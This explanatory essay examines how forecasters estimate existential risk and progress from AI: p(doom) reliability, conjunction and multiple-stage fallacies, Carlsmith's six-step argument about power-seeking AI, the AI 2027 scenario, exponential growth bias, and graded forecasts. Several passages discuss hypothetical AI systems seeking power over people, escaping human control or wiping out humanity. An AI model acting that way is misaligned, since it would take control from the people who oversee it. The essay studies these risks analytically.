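*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, goes further than criticising the scale. By the time they reissued it in 2026, "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI will end in catastrophe, had become a common term in public debate. They say in the new preface that the estimates are no more rigorous than before. They don't accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead. They support numerical forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

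They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count comparable past cases, as a car insurer does, but losing control of a superintelligent machine has, in their view, no close precedent. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones because the system is purely physical, whereas AI risk depends on inventions and political choices. The third is to rely on her own judgement and point to her track record, but a good record of forecasting elections doesn't show that she can forecast extinction.

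Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record would not even reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. For an event with a true probability *p* below 1%, G's Brier score is worse on average by (0.01 − *p*)². If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one question in a hundred is affected, and G's average disadvantage over all questions is

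(0.01)³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003

Chance moves the score on a single question by about 0.3, roughly a million times as much. They conclude that it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that F is better, or a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

The figure of a trillion comes from mixing the rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose researchers instead collect 1,000 unrelated events that G puts at 1% but whose true chance is 1 in 1,000. If G were right, about ten would happen, and there would be only about a 1% chance of three or fewer. At the true rate, about one will happen, so her error will probably be obvious. Researchers can therefore detect overestimates of rare events, though for chances near 1 in a million they would need millions of cases or existing statistics. Even so, people who are good at estimating the chances of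 small accidents may not be good at estimating the chance of extinction.

Forecasters are trying to narrow that gap. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock that forecasts AI-caused losses of increasing size, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and perhaps learn from them about the larger ones. This resembles extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones but is less reliable, because a costly software failure and a deliberate takeover by an AI system might have little in common.

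Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if existential risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, governments should also check that their policies would be good enough if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't make a low estimate any better supported than a high one. They also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about how that risk would change.

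Replacing the numbers with words like "negligible" would hide the problem, since one person may use the word for 1% and another for 1 in a million. The Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass atrocities, cites evidence from the Good Judgment Project that numerical estimates add useful information. But that evidence comes from geopolitical questions whose outcomes could be checked, so it can't show that numerical estimates of extinction risk are informative.

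The most useful reply starts with the decision. A doctoral researcher commenting on the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommends first working out how high the probability would have to be to justify a policy. With invented numbers, suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. The programme is worth its cost if the risk is above

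$10 billion / (0.1 × 8 billion × $1 million) = 1 in 80,000

The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both far above the threshold, so the government doesn't need to know which is closer to the truth, but it does need to find out if either group would have said 1 in 30 million on another scale.

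## Detailed scenarios and chains of steps

Forecasters who distrust a bare guess about the probability of an AI catastrophe commonly either tell a detailed story of how it would happen, or split it into steps, estimate a probability for each and multiply them. Detailed stories tend to make people's estimates too high, and long chains of steps tend to make them too low.

### How a detail can make a forecast more convincing

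Each detail in a forecast is one more thing that has to come true. "A and B" can't be more probable than "B" alone, because B happens in every case where both happen. People who judge the combination to be more probable commit the conjunction fallacy.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, and their mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

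The invasion supplied a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely a break would be *if* Russia invaded, and then anchor on this higher number. Another of their experiments supports the idea that the causal link matters. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack *and* be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% of another group made the error when the second detail was that a different, unrelated man was over 55.

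People made the same kind of mistake with money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered bets on sequences of colours from a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one, but 65% of those who played for real money bet on the longer one, which looked more typical of a mostly green die.

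The forecasters' two averages can't both be right, but the one for suspension alone may have been too low, rather than the one for an invasion and suspension too high. Each group saw only one version, so nobody could have read plain "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*. For the same reason, no forecaster contradicted herself. Someone who had not thought of Poland could reasonably have raised her estimate when she read about it. A detailed story about AI can likewise correct a reader's failure of imagination or make her overconfident, and she may not be able to tell which.

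### Listing the ways something could happen

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains why descriptions matter so much. It treats people as judging descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it feels. The judged probability that hypothesis A is true rather than B is

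P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

With invented numbers, suppose "AI causes a catastrophe this century" has a support of 1 and "it doesn't" has a support of 9. The judged probability of a catastrophe is then 10%. Now replace "a catastrophe" with a list of ways it could happen: terrorists use AI to design a virus, AI systems escape human control, automated weapons start a war, or something else goes wrong. If each of the four has a support of 0.6, the total is 2.4 and the judged probability rises to

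2.4 / (2.4 + 9) = 21%

"A catastrophe" already includes everything on the list. The list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or it may just make them give more weight to possibilities they already had in mind.

Tversky and Koehler found this effect when they asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students estimated that natural causes accounted for 58% of deaths, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the overall estimate was 32% and the separate estimates added up to 53%. The true shares were about 92% and 8%, so listing the causes made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the one for unnatural causes less accurate.

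A forecaster can guard against this effect by listing the possibilities on both sides. In the invented example, she would also list ways to avoid a catastrophe, such as developers fixing the problem, governments stepping in or progress stalling. If that raised the support for "no catastrophe" from 9 to 20, the judged probability of a catastrophe would fall back to 11%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

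The best-known attempt to calculate the risk from advanced AI step by step is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world that accurately represents what they would gain from power over people.

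He estimated the probability of each of six claims about such systems by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table gives the median answers of a group of superforecasters in 2023.

| Claim | Carlsmith | First five raised by 10 points | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building these systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
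| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 25% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 95% | 40% |
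| **All six** | **5%** | **12%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith's result comes from

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Few people could justify choosing 65% over 75% for any of these claims, but raising each of the first five probabilities by ten points more than doubles the result, and lowering each by ten points cuts it to about 2%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, his results ranged from 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Adding eight points to each of the first five probabilities would produce that change.

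He gives middling numbers partly because he expects testing to catch many faults before release, which lowers his number for claim 3, and smaller accidents to serve as warnings, which lowers his number for claim 4. On claim 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, so the world might still recover control. But he also expects less careful companies to use risky systems anyway and push others to follow.

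### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%. He won it.

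The multiplication itself is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier steps as given:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

But people find it hard to imagine how much the earlier steps would change their minds. Suppose AI companies are equally likely to be careless or careful. If they are careless, each of three safety failures has a 90% chance of happening, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, every failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But the first failure would be strong evidence of carelessness. It should raise the probability of the second failure to 82%, and the two together should raise the third to 89%. The right answer is

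0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36%

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the chance that all six happen is 74%. A forecaster who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and writes 80% for each step instead will get 26%.

Finally, some of the steps may be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage was a possible fight at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand. If an outcome can happen without one of the listed steps, multiplying the steps' probabilities gives only a minimum for the probability of the outcome.

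One election is weak evidence against a method, especially when critics chose it because the forecast failed. Arbital concedes that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in 2015, and considers it more likely that he misjudged the remaining stages after Trump had passed four. Yudkowsky recommends against this style of reasoning altogether, which goes too far. The same errors can also exaggerate a risk. If someone lists six things that humanity must get right to survive and gives each a 65% chance, the chance of survival comes out below 8%.

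A long list of separate routes to disaster can also make the risk look too high, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. If a catastrophe could happen in ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance, the total risk is about 18%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 10%, and so gives each route 10%, will get 65%. The way an argument is laid out can therefore affect the estimate. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's chain, in which every claim must be true for disaster to occur, with a model by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough.

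### Does the fallacy explain Carlsmith's 5%?

Carlsmith discussed these objections in his original report. To check whether the number of steps had lowered his answer, he reduced the argument to three claims, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already knew his first answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

He accepts that a catastrophe could happen without all six claims being true, and would add a percentage point or two to cover those cases. In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he doubted that the main routes he had left out made up more than half of the risk. Even if they made up half, the total would be only about 10%. He also replied that a forecaster who refuses to split up a claim may overlook how many things have to go wrong.

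*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021) gives 85%, 95% and 95% for the same three claims, which multiply to 77%. Soares thought even this was too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. But he and Carlsmith used the same number of steps, so that can't explain the difference between 5% and 77%. Carlsmith may have been too reluctant to give high probabilities, but Soares also disagreed with him about the technology and how competently people would respond.

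Open Philanthropy collected a dozen reviews of the argument, with overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Nine reviewers gave a number for each of the six claims, and eight of these reviewers had an overall probability close to the product of their six numbers. Some of them probably got it by multiplying, so the match doesn't show what they would have said if asked for the overall probability directly. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. His six numbers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

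The lowest estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave claim 3 a probability of 0.1% and claim 5 a probability of 0.5%. A reader of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* suggested that people should perhaps be more hesitant to assign very low probabilities in a chain than very high ones. The arithmetic supports this, since raising one step from 95% to 99.9% increases the product by only about 5%, while lowering one from 5% to 0.1% divides it by 50.

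Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports that the superforecasters' median estimates for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, while the median of their overall estimates was 1%. This gap seems to be better evidence of the fallacy, though medians can produce such a gap even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps probabilities of 10% and 100%, another gives them 100% and 10%, and a third gives 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, but the forecasters' own products are 10%, 10% and 1%, which have a median of 10%.

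The superforecasters also answered a version with fewer steps. They put the chance of AGI arriving by 2070 at 40% and, if it did, the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, for a combined 2.4%. If the fallacy were at work, we would expect fewer steps to produce a higher answer, but this question also allowed 130 more years and defined the technology differently.

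The fallacy could plausibly have lowered some of these estimates by a factor of two or even five, but it can't explain why the reviewers' answers differ by a factor of several million. Carlsmith expected most critics to dispute his probabilities for the claims more than his method, and the reviewers mostly did. The steps also make it easier to see where people disagree. The superforecasters thought the first three claims more likely than Carlsmith did, but were much more confident that people would limit the damage. Their 40% for claim 6 is partly a judgement about ethics, so their forecasting record is less relevant there.

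### What a scenario like *AI 2027* is for

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland (another of Carlsmith's reviewers) and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional company whose AI systems increasingly take over its research. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, people slow down and keep control.

A detailed scenario can show how several developments might combine, and writing one forces people to be specific about what they expect. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts the way military planners treat a crisis over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. Planners can also choose in advance which events would make them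 reconsider. For example, the RAND review suggests rethinking long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research. But planners with limited money still have to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and without at least rough probabilities they may choose the most vivid one.

If a scenario contains 20 developments, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has a chance of only about 1%. Its general message, such as that AI will take over most AI research within a few years, can still be probable because it could come true in many other ways. A wrong detail about a company or a month is therefore little evidence against that message. Similarly, early details that come true are little evidence for the scenario's ending if people who expected a different ending also predicted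 them.

Readers may also confuse the probability of a scenario's ending with its probability *if* the earlier events happen. Someone who is convinced that automated research would lead to disaster may conclude that disaster is likely, without asking how likely the automation is. This is question substitution if they don't notice that they have swapped one question for the other.

The title and the two endings of AI 2027 can also mislead. The writers have explained that 2027 was close to their single most likely year for the key developments, but that the years by which they thought them 50% likely were later. A reader who starts by treating the two endings as equally likely will put extinction at 50%, though the writers could have written three or ten endings.

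### When to split a forecast into steps

In a 1994 study, the psychologist Donald MacGregor and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong found that this kind of multiplication helped people estimate very large, uncertain quantities but often made other estimates worse. The quantities had known answers, so the result may not carry over to the probability of an unprecedented event.

A commenter on Carlsmith's draft reported that good forecasters often split geopolitical questions into steps, and that the longest chain he had used had four. He thought this helped because people overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a clash leading to war, and the extra steps lower the estimate. This is one person's experience, and his explanation gives a reason to expect improvement only where the first guess is too high.

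Researchers could measure the effect for AI by randomly giving experts Carlsmith's argument in one, three or six steps. If more steps led to lower answers, the difference would show how much the layout matters, though not which answer was right. Until then, forecasters can take some precautions:

1. **Estimate the outcome directly first.** If the product is very different, look for the steps responsible, and keep both numbers.
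2. **Explain how the earlier steps happened before estimating the next one.** Someone estimating Carlsmith's claim 5 should first describe how AI caused a trillion dollars of damage despite earlier warnings. If her explanation is that governments ignored them, she should expect governments to respond badly again.
3. **Combine steps that depend on the same thing.** If three steps all depend on how careful companies are, estimate the outcome for careful and careless companies separately, then weight the two answers by how likely each kind is.
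4. **Look for routes that skip a step.** Add their probability to the product, without counting any future twice.
5. **Work out the opposite outcome too.** Someone who has listed what must go wrong for a catastrophe should also list what must go right to avoid one. If the two probabilities don't add up to 100%, at least one of them is wrong.
6. **Vary the numbers.** Raise and lower each one by an amount that would be hard to argue against, and publish the range of results.

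## Growth, base rates and the record of past AI forecasts

A forecaster can extend a measured trend or look at how similar cases turned out, instead of writing a scenario or multiplying the probabilities of steps. Both methods can mislead, because people tend to underestimate exponential growth and disagree about which past cases resemble advanced AI. Enough short-range AI forecasts have now come due to be checked against what happened. Most of the forecasts that researchers collected in advance underestimated progress, but some prominent predictions greatly overestimated it.

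### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate such growth, usually by expecting growth closer to a straight line.

The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiments on how people predict exponential growth in 1975. In the best-known one, students at Penn State saw a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and predicted its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000.

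A simple model fitted the answers, according to Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). People did multiply, but by too little. Where the true yearly factor was *e*^*b*, they used

*α* · *e*^(*βb*)

with *α* at 1 or slightly above and *β* typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, *b* is 1. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, a student would multiply by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and would arrive at about 400. Simply adding the last yearly gain of 93 five times would give 613.

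Wagenaar and Timmers found that people predicted growth less accurately when they saw more data. They gave 128 students in Leiden series that covered the same rise with three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers, such as 3, 20 and 148, gave predictions about three times as high as those who saw seven. The researchers suggest that people judge growth from a few differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same rise is split into more steps. If that also holds for technology, someone who follows every new AI model may see the overall rise as smaller than someone who checks once a year does.

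Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth.

How growth is described also matters. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 Swiss university students, none of them in science or engineering, to imagine a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and estimate intuitively how many people would have caught it after 30 days (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). One group read the daily growth rate, and the other read the equivalent doubling time.

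| Description of the growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% per day | 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% per day | 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |

A doubling time lets people attempt the calculation in their heads, since something that doubles every three days doubles ten times in 30 days. But most students still underestimated the result when growth was fast. At the end, more than 80% of each group said that most other participants had underestimated it, so they were aware of the bias but still showed it.

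Working in steps can help people forecast exponential growth. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told Americans how many people in the country had the coronavirus and that the number was doubling every three days. Participants who estimated the number for every third day up to day 15 gave final estimates 173% higher, on average, than those who estimated day 15 directly. Wagenaar's earlier experiments found no benefit from predicting year by year, perhaps because the students had to work out the growth factor themselves. Lammers and colleagues supplied it and chose steps that each needed only one doubling.

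### What the bias would do to an AI forecast

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

Suppose a system's time horizon is one hour, up from half an hour four months ago. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will double six times in two years and reach

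2⁶ = 64 hours

A forecaster who instead adds the last half-hour gain in each of the six periods will expect only 4 hours. A third forecaster might know how to handle exponential growth but expect a doubling every seven months. She would predict

2^(24/7) ≈ 11 hours

If the four-month doubling continues, the second and third forecasters' estimates will both be far too low. Only the second forecaster has exponential growth bias, because the third calculated the growth correctly but used the wrong rate.

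The writer Benjamin Todd describes making a mistake like the third forecaster's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable given what he knew, but AI stayed on the new trend.

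Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. A score can't go above 100%, so it can't grow exponentially for long, and it often follows an S-shaped curve instead. To see what that means for a forecaster, imagine that an AI system's odds of solving a typical problem double every quarter, starting from a score of 2%. Its scores will be roughly

2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%

A straight-line forecast from the first two scores adds two points a quarter and reaches 16% at the end of the series, while one from the middle scores soon exceeds 100%. Todd writes that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

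### The outside view and the choice of a reference class

Kahneman distinguished two ways of making a forecast. A forecaster who takes the inside view starts from the details of the case. Someone renovating a kitchen, for example, adds up the time for the plumbing, the tiles and the cupboards, and gets six weeks. To take the outside view, she starts instead from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. She asks how long her neighbours' kitchens took, learns that most took three months, and adjusts from there if hers is unusual.

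The outside view works well for kitchens because people agree on what a similar kitchen is. For AI, the choice of reference class can decide the answer. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how. For a forecaster who knows only that people have tried something for *n* years without success, it puts the chance of success within the next *m* years at

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

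Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956, when the field got its name. Applying Laplace's rule of succession to those 70 years of failure gives a 22% chance of success in the next 20 years. But a forecaster could argue that only the years since 2012 are comparable, because large neural networks started to win image-recognition contests that year. Counting only those 14 years of failure gives 57%. The rule doesn't determine which starting year is right, and arguing for either one depends on details of how AI works, so the forecaster has to use the inside view again.

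Other reference classes give different answers. Past predictions that human-level AI was about to arrive all failed, which is a reason to doubt the next one. But AI systems have often passed tests within a few years that looked hard when researchers designed them, which is a reason to take such predictions more seriously. Annual growth of 15% in the world economy has no modern precedent, so a forecaster who defines advanced AI as AI that causes such growth will start with a probability close to zero.

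The XPT's superforecasters gave very different answers depending on how the organisers described advanced AI (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They gave a 50% chance that by 2060 a system could pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. They gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much as that would. They gave a 3.8% chance that global economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year by 2070.

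The answers may differ because these are different events. But the question about conversation might also make forecasters think of the history of AI tests, and the question about growth might make them think of the history of the economy. Either way, the forecasters can't have been entirely consistent, because in the same survey their median for growth above 15% by *2100* was 3%, lower than their median for 2070.

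The tournament's teams argued about reference classes. Some forecasters cited impressive recent progress as a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. Others replied that this gave the recent past too much weight relative to the longer record.

### Forecasts from 2022

The XPT has the best-documented early record, because its organisers collected the forecasts before ChatGPT came out and scored them once they knew the outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group gave to what AI went on to achieve by mid-2025:

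| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the people with the better general forecasting record were further off.

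The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

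The forecasters predicted growth in carbon capture that did not happen, so a general inability to imagine fast growth would not explain these results. In both fields, the domain experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about carbon capture. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

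Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat the trend rule. This is a good reason to work out what the trend implies before consulting anyone. The comparison covers all the subjects in the tournament, so it does not show that the simple rules predicted AI progress well. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, such as the use of a weapon, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well for those questions, but would have been very inaccurate for the AI tests.

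### Forecasts from 2025

By 2025 forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress, and many of their forecasts were still too low. In late 2025, the median expert on LEAP's panel expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

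That miss was smaller than it looks. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the test then had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. AI as a whole had therefore gone from three solved problems to five. Still, the experts had expected the best single model to take another five years to reach 33%.

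Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared his own forecasts and other people's with events:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
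| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most panelists had expected even less progress on the two tests than Todd, so their forecasts were further off than his. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that experts underestimated it less. Todd scored his own forecasts and chose which to include, but he also reports one that may prove too high, a median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

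The largest surprise was in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, the median answer for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Todd cautions that nobody has formally validated it yet, which could take years, but by October AI had solved many less famous open problems.

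Biosecurity experts also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed 46 of them and 22 top forecasters about how AI might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Most of the experts thought AI would not reach one critical capability threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. The respondents estimated that recent AI capabilities could make such an epidemic two to five times as likely. The experts' error about timing doesn't show whether these risk estimates are accurate.

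Another group did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (forecast 40%, actual 40.7%) and on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. They were too high on the programming test SWE-bench Verified (forecast 88%, actual 81%) and too low on the computer-use test OSWorld (forecast 60%, actual 73%) and the cybersecurity test Cybench (forecast 62%, actual 82%). Some who explained their low Cybench forecasts cited the test's difficulty but did not extend the trend in its scores.

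People who followed AI closely could therefore forecast test scores fairly well a year ahead. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 2030 were at least as accurate as those who expected it sooner, so a belief in early HLMI does not explain the accuracy.

Even this group badly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, while Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from Epoch AI's figure. The outdated starting figure therefore accounts for roughly half of the error in proportional terms, and the rest came from underestimating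 growth, which was 4.8 times.

### Predictions that ran ahead of events

The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measurable quantities. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means that reality kept pace and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. At that pace, a development that the scenario put 12 months away would take about 18. By July, with more data, the figure looked more like 0.75.

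Lifland and Kokotajlo's result depends on how they averaged. Grouping similar predictions first gave between 0.58 and 0.66, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They were grading their own work, though they did not choose the most flattering figure. Revenue, by contrast, has grown faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's figure at about $65 billion.

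Company leaders' forecasts have been more clearly wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions and had settled five by September 2026. It counts only one of those five as correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

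Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That forecast was also wrong for the industry as a whole. By January 2026, however, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's own code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

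A prediction that comes true late gets no credit in the ledger, which is partly why the ledger's assessment is so much harsher than Todd's. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done well. But the difference between six and 18 months may matter a lot to an investor or a regulator. Five predictions are also too few to establish anyone's accuracy, particularly since the ledger consists of the most prominent ones, which people remember partly because they were extreme.

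Some predicted dates keep moving back. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an earlier article by Todd, observes that Musk has said almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. The reader adds that Amodei spoke of something like AGI in two to three years and gave the same range 20 months later. Allowing for a fixed delay will not correct a forecast whose date moves back as fast as time passes.

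Optimism about AI has a long history. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. More modest expert forecasts have sometimes held up. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 round of ESPAI six years later and suggested, as a first impression, that the experts had neither overestimated nor underestimated the pace of progress.

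Expectations also swung within 2025. Many people in the industry had hoped that systems trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, would also get better at messier work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that this mostly did not happen that year, and that enthusiasm faded as a result.

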